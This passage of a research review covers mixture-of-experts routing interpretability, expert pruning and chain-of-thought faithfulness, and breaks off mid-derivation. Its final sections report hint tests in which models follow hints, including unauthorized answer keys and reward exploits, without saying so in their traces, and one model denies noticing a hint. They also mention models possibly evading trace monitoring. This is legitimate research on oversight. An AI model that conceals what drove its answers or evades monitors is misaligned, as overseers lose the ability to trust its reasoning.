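### One subject or many small ones

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) proposed in *RouterInterp* that people fail to find an expert's subject because they look for only one. Text contains far more narrow topics than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several. Under what they call the domain specialisation hypothesis, these topics are related, such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, while under the superposed specialisation hypothesis they are unrelated.

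Unrelated topics might share an expert because they seldom occur together and so rarely interfere with each other. Lasy and colleagues also point to load balancing. If a batch covers only a few subjects, the router must spread each subject over many experts to keep the load even. This may not apply to OLMoE, since its batches of four million tokens should cover many subjects.

They used sparse autoencoders to find the narrow topics. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a hidden state as the sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large dictionary. The dictionary for gpt-oss-20b had 131,072 features, with 64 or 128 in use per token. Many features are active on texts with something recognisable in common, such as words for injuries.

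Lasy and colleagues then looked for the features that help get each expert chosen. They defined an expert's margin as its logit minus the logit it must exceed to be chosen. If the router chooses two of four experts, and their logits are 2.00, 1.90, 1.89 and −1, the first three have margins of 0.11, 0.01 and −0.01. They used gradients to estimate how much removing a feature would lower an expert's margin, and preferred features that raised the margin mainly on tokens where the router chose that expert.

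A language model described each feature, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by topic. For a typical expert, the 20 best features fell into 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE. Lasy and colleagues say the features would fall into a single cluster if experts specialised by domain, and into about 16.6 under random assignment.

Experts are therefore more coherent than chance but far from specializing in one subject. The prediction of a single cluster is rather strict, though, since a true medical expert could easily have features in three or four of the 50 clusters, for instance if diseases and anatomy were separate. The method also assigned each feature to at most one expert, which might have split some related groups. Even so, 11 clusters are hard to reconcile with a single broad domain, and so are the individual descriptions.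 One expert handled both instructions for compiling C programs and the names of spices and herbs. Another handled bruises, blisters, diodes, resistors and the endings of brand names.

They also repeated Mixtral's domain test on gpt-oss-20b, using about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. For each expert and domain, they divided the domain's share of the expert's tokens by its share of all tokens, so a ratio of 1 means no preference. Most ratios were close to 1, but a few experts had strong preferences for code or scientific papers. OLMoE's arXiv expert would score about 8 on this measure if it handled 12.5% of all tokens. Strong preferences exist, then, but they seem to be unusual.

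#### How good are the descriptions?

RouterInterp, the method itself, produces a written description of when the router picks an expert. Claude Sonnet 5, a language model, wrote each description from examples of the expert's 45 best features. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then used it to judge 100 new passages with certain tokens highlighted. In 15 of them the router had sent the highlighted tokens to the expert, and in the other 85 it had not chosen the expert at all. These are the F1 scores:

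| Basis for the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting that the expert is active | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| The 100 tokens that most often go to the expert | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Description based on the expert's largest outputs | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp description | 0.49 | 0.60 |

A list of frequent tokens is hardly better than always giving the same answer, so the kind of vocabulary list that makes experts look specialised describes their routing poorly. More than half of RouterInterp's advantage over such a list on gpt-oss-20b didn't depend on the features. The score was 0.42 when the language model wrote its description from ordinary passages alone that had activated the expert, and adding the features raised it only to 0.49.

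A score of 0.49 still leaves a lot unexplained. With one version of the dictionary, descriptions identified 64% of the passages that had gone to the expert, and 47% of their positive predictions were correct. The features may still contain the missing information. A statistical classifier that used them directly to predict routing in layer 12, a somewhat different task, scored 0.73. It scored 0.19 when limited to the strongest feature of each token. An accurate account of routing may therefore need to combine more features than fit in a description people would want to read.

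### Do the findings conflict?

Wang and colleagues' results fit fairly well with those of Lasy and colleagues, although Wang's group emphasises that routing is hard for people to interpret and Lasy's that people can meaningfully understand it. Wang and colleagues concluded that understanding specialisation is at least as hard as understanding hidden states. RouterInterp still faces that difficulty, because it has to break the hidden states into features before it can explain routing, and it depends on how well the autoencoder does this. Both groups also reject the idea that an expert normally has one subject.

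The two papers differ partly because they address different questions. The 60% overlap comes from adding up expert use over entire solutions, which could hide a regular pattern in single tokens. RouterInterp used existing texts from the Pile, so its descriptions might work less well while a model is writing its own answer, which is when Wang and colleagues saw the routing change unpredictably. Neither paper shows that the other's measurements are wrong. The remaining disagreement is about how much of the hidden state researchers can hope to explain, and a score of 0.49 doesn't settle that.

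Other researchers have looked for patterns in units smaller or larger than an expert. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked the neurons inside the experts of six models by how much they contributed on different kinds of text. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different domains. A domain's top neurons were in experts that also served other domains, though some experts held a disproportionate number of them and tended to receive more of that domain's tokens. This would explain how domains can influence routing without each expert specializing in one domain. But "domain" here partly reflects format, because multiple-choice and free-form texts of the same kind shared only about 35% of their top neurons.

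Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, followed tokens across layers. In gpt-oss-20b, tokens that went to the same sequence of experts in layers 8 to 16 often had related meanings, even in different languages. For example, the English and Chinese words for "overseas" shared a path. With 32 experts and nine layers, there are about 35 trillion possible paths, so tokens that share one must be similar in many ways, and fairly coherent groups are to be expected. Paths may be easier to interpret than single experts, but there are far too many for a short explanation.

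### Explaining the router and explaining the answer

Even a perfect description of a router would not explain the model's answer. Ye and colleagues split each hidden state into a part that determines the router's choice and a part that has no effect on it. The chosen experts process both parts, so two tokens can have identical router logits, go to the same experts with the same weights, and leave the layer with very different hidden states. In the middle layers of the six models they studied, the token's identity and the text's language were mostly in the part that has no effect on routing.

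*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) distinguishes specialisation in the tokens that reach an expert from specialisation in the words that the expert makes more likely in the output. An expert might receive tokens from any subject and still consistently promote the same few words. Its routing would then look unspecialised even though its effect on the output was specific.

Suppose a model recommends a drug, and one of its experts usually receives medical terms. RouterInterp might correctly explain that the router picked this expert because the token was the name of an illness, but that explains only one choice in one layer. The recommendation also depends on what the expert computed, on the other experts, on attention, and on later layers. *What Gets Activated* (2026) separates "domain experts", which the router tends to choose for a type of text, from "driver experts", which have a large causal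 effect on performance. Identifying a driver expert requires an intervention, such as removing the expert and checking whether the answer changes.

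## Whether routing weights show which experts matter

Anyone who runs a mixture-of-experts model can record how often the router picks each expert and how much weight it gives that expert. Neither number measures how much the output would change without the expert. As with attention, an expert with a large weight adds little if its output is a short vector. Removing an expert may also change little if another expert adds nearly the same thing, or if later layers can get the same information from the token's hidden state, which the residual path carries past the experts.

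Training doesn't force use and importance to agree. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, point out that the loss depends only on the experts that ran. If y is the layer's output and s_j is the router's score for a chosen expert j, the gradient of the loss L is

∂L/∂s_j = g_j ∇L · (E_j(x) − y)

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to y. For every expert that did not run, it is zero. Training therefore compares each chosen expert with the mixture of chosen experts, but never with the alternatives.

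Yoon and colleagues tested those alternatives on correct solutions to hard mathematics problems. In the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, they replaced the eight experts that the router chose with 32 other sets of eight, and compared the probability that each set gave to the next token of the solution. When the alternatives gave that token an average probability above 90%, the router's set gave the highest probability of the 33 sets on 51.9% of tokens, but the choice of set made almost no difference. When the alternatives' average was 50% or less, the router's set was best on only 0.8% of tokens, and the best alternative raised the average probability from 40.2% to 60.6%.

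Picking the best of 32 sets afterwards exaggerates that gap, since one of them will usually do well by luck. The router's set was among the top ten on 36.7% of these tokens, compared with 30% for a random ranking, so its choices were roughly average. Still, where the choice of experts mattered, a high router score was weak evidence that those experts were the right ones.

### An audit of usage statistics

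Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether four usage statistics predict the effect of removing an expert: how often the router picks the expert, its average routing weight when it runs, the average size of its output, and how much its output varies. They computed these on Wikipedia text for OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, at five layers of each model. Engineers rely on such statistics for pruning, which means permanently deleting experts to save memory.

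That gives 60 combinations of statistic and layer, or cells. In each cell, they did the following at 200 token positions:

1. They ranked the experts that the router had chosen at that position by the statistic.
2. They set the output of the highest-ranked expert to zero and recorded how much the loss on the next token rose.
3. They restored that expert and did the same with the lowest-ranked one.
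4. They subtracted the second change in loss from the first.

If the statistic shows which experts matter, the differences should tend to be positive. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences followed a bell curve, a d of 0.2 would mean the higher-ranked expert mattered more at about 58% of positions. To pass, a cell needed a t-test p-value below 0.0025, a threshold that corrects for running 20 tests per model. The Wilcoxon test, which is less sensitive to extreme values, also had to agree.

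No cell passed. The largest effect, 0.222, was for output variation in Qwen's last layer. A t-test of this effect gave p = 0.002, but a Wilcoxon test gave p = 0.036, and Engmann and colleagues treated the result as noise.

Engmann and colleagues then ranked the experts by their routing weights at the token being tested. This ranking had an effect of 0.231 (p = 0.0013) in OLMoE's last layer, the only one of 15 layers where the effect passed the t-test at the corrected threshold of 0.01. They argue that this result rules out low statistical power as the reason for the other null results.

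This argument is weak. OLMoE's last-layer result fails the same rule that disqualified Qwen's, because its Wilcoxon test gave p = 0.019, which is above 0.01. The two models' effects are also almost the same size. Detecting one effect of 0.231 doesn't show that the test would detect smaller ones. With 200 positions, a true effect of 0.2 would pass the stricter t-test only about 40% of the time. Engmann and colleagues do acknowledge that their estimates are uncertain by about 0.14 either way, and they claim only that no statistic has a reliably positive effect, not that the effects are zero.

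Taken together, their own results suggest that some of the effects are small but real:

| Ranking | Layers with a positive effect, out of 15 | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| How often the router picks the expert | 10 | 0.03 |
| Average size of output | 14 | 0.06 |
| Average routing weight | 8 | 0.01 |
| Variation in output | 12 | 0.06 |
| Routing weight at the token itself | 13 | 0.08 |

A useless ranking would have a positive effect in about half the layers, so 14 out of 15 would be very unlikely by chance if the layers were independent. But an average d of 0.08 is far too small to justify treating the expert with the largest weight as the reason for an output. Average routing weight did worst, although it sounds most like a measure of importance.

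Qwen's experts with higher routing weights tended to move the layer's output further, with rank correlations between 0.56 and 0.74 in the five layers tested. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because removing an expert subtracts its weight times its output. A large change in a layer's output may still have little effect on the model's prediction.

### How redundant the experts are

Engmann and colleagues also removed several experts at once from one layer of OLMoE, starting with the highest-weighted. In layers 0, 1, 7, 8 and 9, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the average loss by at most 0.083 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural), equivalent to about an 8% lower probability for the correct token. In the last layer, removing one expert raised the average loss by 0.082 nats, and removing seven raised it by 0.431, equivalent to about a 35% lower probability.

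The effect of removing experts varied widely between tokens. Removing seven raised the loss by a median of less than 0.02 nats in every layer tested, including the last. But at the worst-affected 5% of positions, the loss rose by at least 2.6 nats in the last layer, which makes the correct token about 14 times less likely. In one of the earlier layers, it rose by at least 0.7 nats at the worst 5%, enough to halve the probability. So the experts are redundant for most tokens but not all, and a reader can't tell from an average whether a particular output is one of the exceptions.

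Engmann and colleagues describe layers 0 to 9 as redundant, although they did not test layers 2 to 6. They also changed only one layer at a time, so the other layers could compensate. Experts can matter a great deal collectively even when a model hardly needs any one of them. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that zeroing all the experts in two small models raised perplexity from 33.9 to 494.5 in one and from 34.6 to 846.9 in the other.

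Redundancy also complicates the evidence in favour of routing weights. In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeekMoE with just the highest-weighted of its six chosen experts, and perplexity rose by only about 5%. They concluded that this expert contributes the most and the others very little. But when Engmann and colleagues kept only the lowest-weighted expert in OLMoE, it did little harm in most of the layers they tested. To show that the weights identify the expert that contributes the most, Chaudhari and colleagues would also need to run DeepSeekMoE with only the lowest-weighted of the six.

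### Why pruning can still succeed

Engmann and colleagues think pruning by usage statistics works because a model can do without almost any of its experts, so almost any ranking will pick ones it doesn't need. This is a reasonable explanation for light pruning. In Mixtral, deleting one randomly chosen expert from every layer lowered accuracy on a set of exam questions from 44.83% to 41.94%, according to *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026). But deleting four of the eight experts in each layer lowered it to 16.31%.

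Heavier pruning makes the ranking much more important. Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, deleted most or half of the 128 experts in every layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B and tested what was left on mathematics problems, where the full model scores 96.4%:

| How they chose the experts to keep | 64 kept | 32 kept |
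|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| How often the router picks the expert | 66.3% | 1.4% |
| Weight times output size, averaged over uses | 94.7% | 76.1% |
| As a set that best reproduces the layer's output | 95.5% | 83.5% |

Usage frequency is plainly better than chance here, and *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (2026) also found frequency and average routing score to be effective guides for pruning. These results seem to conflict with the audit, but the two kinds of test measure different things. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, estimate the damage from deleting expert j as

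D_j = Σ_t g_j,t ‖E_j(x_t)‖

where the sum runs over all tokens t on which the expert runs. An expert can therefore have a high score because it runs often, because it gets large weights, or because its outputs are large.

Suppose one expert runs on 20% of tokens and another on 1%, and deleting either raises the loss by 0.02 nats on each token where it would have run. Deleting the common expert then raises the average loss by 0.004 nats, and deleting the rare one raises it by 0.0002, so an engineer choosing between them should delete the rare one. But the audit would show no difference between them, because it compares two experts at a token where both run. How often an expert runs can therefore predict the average effect of deleting it without predicting its importance to a particular output.

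The total loss in accuracy from deleting rarely used experts also depends on the texts used to count usage. Liu and colleagues deleted the least used quarter of OLMoE's experts. The full model solved 68.2% of a set of school mathematics problems. The pruned model solved 3.3% when they counted usage on general web text and 59.3% when they counted it on mathematical text.

Frequency can also miss an expert that the router seldom picks but that contributes a lot when it runs. *REAP the Experts* (2025) gives this as a reason to use the ranking in the third row of the table, which averages over an expert's uses instead of adding them up. But any ranking that scores experts one at a time has trouble with duplicates, as the additive scores in AT2 do, because the model can lose either duplicate but not both. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues avoid this by choosing the whole set of experts together,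 which helps most when few experts remain.

### Experts with large effects

Removing just a few particular experts can severely damage a model. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, removed three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and its perplexity rose from 8.70 to 59.86. Removing three random experts left perplexity at 8.71. Removing the original three also reduced the model's score on a mathematics test, taken with written-out reasoning, from 88.0% to 1.4%, and the model repeated itself until it reached its output limit.

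Su and colleagues found these "super experts" by looking for extremely large values in the experts' outputs, not by counting how often they run. Extreme values alone don't show that an expert matters, since removing three last-layer experts that also produced them left perplexity at 8.71. The super experts are in early layers, where their outputs create the attention sink on the first token. Removing them reduced attention to that token by about 90%.

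An audit like Engmann and colleagues' could easily miss super experts. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two, in layers 3 and 4, but the audit tested only layers 1, 7, 13, 20 and 26. It also measured only the prediction at the position where an expert was missing, whereas a super expert processes the first token and affects predictions throughout the text. The router does give super experts exceptionally high scores on the first token, but an average over all tokens would obscure this.

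Super experts also make poor explanations of particular answers. They were the same for encyclopedia text, mathematics and code, so the model needs them regardless of what it outputs. Removing an expert can show that it is necessary, but not that it is related to the content of the output.

Other studies changed the routing weights instead of removing experts. *What Gets Activated* identifies its "driver experts" by slightly changing the router's scores and measuring how much the output probabilities change. This tests how sensitive the model is to a different mixture of experts, not what it would do without the expert. Multiplying the driver experts' scores by 0.8 lowered a DeepSeek model's accuracy at recognising emotions in dialogue from 60.8% to 51.5%, while doing the same to its domain experts lowered accuracy to 55.6%. In Mixtral, however, reducing the domain experts' scores hurt performance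 slightly more than reducing the driver experts' scores.

In *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the two experts in DeepSeek-R1 whose activation was most strongly associated with the marker that opens the model's reasoning, and multiplied their weights by 64. The model then solved 25 of 30 competition problems instead of 22. The researchers had chosen the multiplier on those same problems, but on 30 new ones the score also rose, from 19 to 22. With so few problems, this is modest evidence that the two experts affect reasoning, but it does not show that they control reasoning when their weights are left unchanged. Wang and colleagues call the "cognitive expert" a hypothetical construct.

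Removing a single expert can have more specific effects in models with purpose-built routing. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that removing one expert from such a model cut the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9% after a sentence about a serious diagnosis.

### Weights over earlier layers

Some models also route information between layers. In an ordinary transformer, the residual path adds the outputs of all earlier layers with equal weight. Block Attention Residuals, a recent alternative, groups the layers into blocks and gives each attention or feed-forward step a weighted mixture of the outputs of earlier blocks. The weights come from a softmax, so we can see how much each step takes from each source.

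Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, compared two models of this kind with 0.6 billion parameters each. One was an ordinary transformer that Javadov loaded into the new architecture after training. The software fills in its weights with a fixed formula. With S sources available, the current block gets

e³ / (S − 1 + e³)

and the others share the rest equally. This is 0.953 for two sources and 0.742 for eight, with an average of 0.840 over the model's layers. The measured average was also 0.840. The weights looked like a finding about the model, but they were the same for every input.

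The weights would still pass a removal test. Removing the current block lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 8.24, while removing any other source lowered it by at most 0.02. The weights correctly describe how the wrapped model mixes its sources, but they can't explain why two prompts of the same length get different answers.

The second model learned its weights during training. Javadov gave it 200 artificial prompts that list names with associated words and then ask for the word that belongs to one name. For each source, the table gives the average weight and the drop in log-probability after removing the source and rescaling the other weights:

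| Source | Weight in attention steps | Drop | Weight in feed-forward steps | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial token vectors | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Latest finished block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

In the feed-forward steps, the current block had the largest weight, but removing it made the correct answer only about 3.5 times less likely. Removing the initial token vectors, which had a weight of 0.228, made the correct answer about 590 times less likely. In the attention steps, too, the source with the largest weight wasn't the most important one.

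Removing a source with weight α and rescaling the other weights shifts the mixture by α / (1 − α) times the difference between the mixture and that source. Removing a source that closely resembles the mixture can therefore have little effect, even if the source has a large weight.

The comparison is not quite fair, however. Javadov averaged the weights over all layers, and only at the last token of prompts that the model answered correctly. Almost the whole effect of the initial token vectors came from the first third of the layers. The first four layers can draw on only two sources, so the initial vectors may well have had a weight far above 0.228 in the layers where they mattered. Comparing the weights with the effects of removal layer by layer would settle this. The results also come from one small trained model that answered 54% of the prompts correctly, when guessing among the four options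 would give 25%.

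## Whether reasoning traces mention what moved the answer

Attention weights, gates and routing weights are numbers, so people who use them as explanations have to supply the reasons themselves. A reasoning trace contains reasons in words, so researchers can test it more directly by giving a model a reason to pick a particular answer and checking whether the trace mentions it.

### How models learn to write traces

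A language model first learns to predict the next token of text that people wrote, including textbook solutions and forum answers. So when a prompt contains a few worked examples, like those of Wei and colleagues, the model continues in the same style. A textbook solution explains why an answer is right, but it doesn't describe how its author found the answer, let alone how a neural network would.

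Developers now also train models to reason by reinforcement learning. The model writes a trace t and an answer a to a problem x, and a program checks the answer and gives it a reward R(a). In its simplest form, training then adjusts the parameters in the direction of

R(a) ∇ log p(t, a | x)

averaged over many attempts, where p is the probability the model gave to that trace and answer. The reward depends only on the answer. If the answer is right, training makes the whole trace more likely, whatever it contains.

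Suppose a prompt includes a remark that the answer is B, and B is right. In one attempt, the model writes in its trace that it is relying on the remark. In another, it invents a calculation that ends in B. If the reward depends only on the final answer, both attempts earn the same reward. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, notes that such rewards put no direct pressure on the quality of the trace, and cites DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose traces mixed languages and were hard to read. Rewarding readability can fix that, but a readable trace can still leave out the remark. Training does favour traces that help the model reach the right answer, but those traces need not report what determined the answer.

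### The hint test

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the most common test of whether traces report an influence:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the trace from the second run mentions the hint.

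The result is

mention rate = (changed answers whose trace mentions the hint) / (all changed answers)

The test has an advantage over comparing attention with gradients, because the experimenter knows at least one thing that influenced the answer. But it checks only whether the trace mentions that one influence. Barez and colleagues point out that a high mention rate doesn't guarantee that the other steps in the trace affected the answer, or that the trace includes every important factor.

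Step 3 is also not clear-cut, because most models choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, ran three small open models 200 to 500 times on each question, with and without a remark that a professor, a friend or a dog thinks the answer is a particular option. Over most of the range, the remark added a roughly constant amount on average to the log-odds of that option, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. Remarks citing the professor had the largest effect, and those citing the dog had about as much effect as those citing the friend.

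If the remark added 1.25, for example, an option with a probability of 0.3 would rise to 0.6. Running the question once without the hint and once with it would then show a switch to the hinted option 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.6). Two runs without any hint would show the same switch 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3). Half of the apparent effects could therefore be chance, and leaving out a hint that made no difference isn't a flaw in a trace. Young reduced this problem by having the models always pick the most probable token. Even then, a small change in wording can change the answer when two options are almost equally probable, and Young didn't compare the hints with irrelevant sentences.

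The test also misses hints that strengthen an answer without changing it. The same remark would raise an option's probability from 0.6 to 0.84, but if the model picks that option with and without the remark, the test doesn't count the case.

### Early results

According to Barez and colleagues, the first well-known results came from Turpin and colleagues in 2023. Turpin's team biased prompts to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, for instance by putting the correct option in the same position in every example question. The models then often picked that position even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by up to 36% on a suite of tasks, and the traces contained arguments for the wrong answers but no mention of the position.

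In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the hint test to models trained to reason at length. Traces mentioned the hint about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer, according to Young's summary in *Lie to Me*. When reinforcement learning had taught models to exploit hints for reward, the traces mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time.

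In Chua and Evans's test, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint that changed its answer 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacked the same reasoning training. Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Most hint tests use only wrong hints, so their results may overstate how often traces mention information that helped.

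### Twelve open-weight models

Young's *Lie to Me* tested 12 reasoning models with publicly available parameters, the largest with 685 billion, on 498 exam-style questions from MMLU and GPQA. Five kinds of hint changed 10,276 answers in total. Young also tried moving the hinted option to the first position, but this changed only 186 answers and added no text for a trace to mention.

Claude Sonnet 4, another language model, judged whether each trace treated the hint as a reason for the answer. The last column of the table comes from a second classifier, which counts looser mentions of the hint.

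| Hint | Answers changed | Hint was a reason (Claude Sonnet 4) | Looser classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A metadata tag lists it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorized access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

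Young suggests that traces rarely mention social pressure because deferring to others conflicts with models' training to reason independently, and that they mention stolen answer keys because training encourages models to flag ethical violations. The study tests neither idea. The wording of the hints may also matter, since the answer-key hint told the model to use the information, which makes it harder to leave unmentioned.

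The overall rate was 69.7%, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, and ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. GPT-OSS-120B's rate was 84.9% overall but only 16.7% when the hint was an answer it had supposedly given earlier.

The number of parameters active per token explained only about 7% of the variation between models. Young concludes that training method matters more than size, but the 12 models also differ in family, age and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training method. Each model's rate also covers only the answers that changed, so the models were scored on different sets of answers. Answers changed in 20.2% of hinted runs for MiniMax-M2.5 and 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. A model that ignores hints from professors but follows stolen answer keys would score higher than one that follows both, even if their traces mentioned each kind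 of hint equally often.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a judge with a broader definition of acknowledgment. Any of these could have raised the score, so the two figures don't show that traces became more faithful between 2025 and 2026.

#### The trace and the final answer

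Many users read only the final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young searched traces and final answers separately for words connected with the hint, in 10,506 cases where a model had followed one:

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Trace doesn't | 0.5% | 11.8% |

For GPT-OSS-120B, 93.0% of traces contained such a word, but none of the 819 final answers did. For Qwen3.5-27B, only 19.6% of cases had a mention in the trace but not in the final answer. With the professor hint, 58.8% of cases had a mention in both the trace and the final answer.

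In *Lie to Me*, Young describes this gap as systematic suppression, but length is a simpler explanation for at least part of it. Traces often run to thousands of tokens, while the prompt asked the model only to select an option, and a one-line answer has no room for reasons. The word lists used to detect mentions also included "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in a long argument about chemistry. Young calls the method conservative because it misses paraphrases, but it probably overcounts mentions in traces. Whatever the cause of the gap, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

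Outsiders can't easily repeat these tests on the newest closed models, because the developers release only summaries of the traces, and a summary may omit a hint that the full trace mentions. The developers' own statements concern broader behaviour rather than hints. Anthropic considers the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 a good reflection of what the model goes on to do. OpenAI warns that models in the class of GPT-6 Astra could evade its monitoring of traces, though the evidence so far comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the models to try.

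### What counts as a mention

The measured rate depends heavily on how researchers decide that a trace mentions a hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces:

- A list of 38 search patterns, such as references to what the professor suggested, found a mention in 74.4%.
- A pipeline that used the patterns first and sent the remaining traces to a panel of three language models found one in 82.6%. This is the looser classifier in the table of hints.
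- Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the hint was a reason for the answer, said yes for 69.7%.

The pipeline and Claude Sonnet 4 disagreed most about the hint in which a professor suggests an answer. A typical trace mentions that the professor suggested B, then works through the chemistry and also arrives at B. The search patterns count this as a mention of the hint. Claude Sonnet 4 does not, because the trace presents the chemistry as the reason for the answer. Of the 2,034 traces with this hint, 883 passed the pipeline but not Claude Sonnet 4, and only two passed Claude Sonnet 4 but not the pipeline.

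Young finds both readings defensible, but they suit different purposes. A mention of the hint may be enough when scanning traces for signs of outside influence. Someone who wants to know why the model chose B needs the stricter standard, because every trace in the set comes from a case where the answer changed to match the hint. If the hint caused that change, a trace that attributes the answer to independent analysis gives the wrong reason.

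The choice of classifier also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 under the pipeline, with 98.9%, and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. *Lie to Me* describes the rankings as stable across the two classifiers, which is inconsistent with these figures.

Classifiers can also produce similar overall rates while disagreeing about individual traces. For the grader hint, the two rates were only 2.9 points apart, but the classifiers disagreed on 543 of the 2,829 traces, in both directions. Young concludes that the choice of classifier barely matters for this hint, but it matters a good deal when judging a particular trace.

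There is no human benchmark to show which classifier is more accurate. The panel saw only the first 4,000 characters of each trace, although a typical trace from OLMo-3-7B was several times that long. The results for the search patterns are also inconsistent, because the rates given for each hint imply an overall rate of about 82%, not the reported 74.4%.

Search patterns can also miscount responses in less obvious ways. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, planted wrong hints in questions to 11 models and reports that 20.7% of responses acknowledged them. That figure includes questions where the model ignored the hint, so it isn't a mention rate in the sense used above. When Mehta instructed the models to look for hints, the figure rose to 100%, but 68.2% of responses to questions with no hint also counted as reporting one. Mehta concludes that the instruction makes models report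 hints that don't exist. However, the patterns included "hint", "notice" and "observe", so a response such as "I noticed no hints" would also have counted.

Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint. In the ordinary condition 99.4% said yes, which Mehta takes as evidence that they had deliberately left it out. But the question containing the hint was still in the conversation, so a model could have first noticed the hint when asked about it. The paper also lists 317 trials in which a model followed a hint and then denied noticing it, but its percentages allow only about 33.

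### Omission and misreporting

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test treats an incomplete trace as an unfaithful one. A transformer does many computations in parallel, and a trace has to compress them into a single line of argument, so it will leave out some influences even if everything in it is accurate. They tested this on three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with three kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, a metadata tag, and black squares marking the suggested option. The hint test flagged at least 80% of the traces as unfaithful.

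Many of the flagged traces passed other tests. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced the trace with three dots, the answer changed for roughly 20% to 40% of Llama-3.2-3B's flagged traces with the professor hint. For the other two models, it changed for fewer than 20% in most cases. They also trained models to forget one step of a trace at a time. For Llama-3.2-3B, forgetting at least one of the steps changed the answer for half or more of the flagged traces they could test.

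The forgetting test is lenient, because a single step is enough for the whole trace to pass. More importantly, both tests measure whether the content of the trace is connected to the answer, so a trace containing a calculation invented to justify the professor's choice could pass both.

#### Drawing more samples

Zaman and Srivastava's second argument is that mentions become more common when a model gets more attempts. They sampled 128 traces for each question. If n of them reach the hinted answer and c of those mention the hint, the chance that a random k of the n include at least one mention is

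faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With four traces, one of which mentions the hint, faithful@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. They then averaged this over questions. They reasoned that the figure should rise with k if traces are merely incomplete and stay flat if they are really unfaithful.

With the professor hint, faithful@16 was close to 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B and below 0.5 for the two Llama models. With the metadata tag and the black squares, it hardly rose, and Zaman and Srivastava accept this as a sign of genuine unfaithfulness.

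The rise is weak evidence for their view, because faithful@k increases with k for any model that sometimes mentions the hint, whatever the reason for its omissions. If each trace had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 traces would mention it 89% of the time. But a user normally gets one trace, and would learn about the hint 13% of the time. Drawing more traces also doesn't give any trace more space, so the result doesn't show that tight length limits cause the omissions. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, long traces also left out hints, which suggests that space isn't the main problem.

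#### Influence through the trace

The third argument is stronger. A hint can affect the answer directly, or it can change the trace, which then affects the answer. Let x be the question alone, x_h the question with the hint, c the trace the model wrote without the hint, and c_h the trace it wrote with the hint but without mentioning it. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, the two effects are

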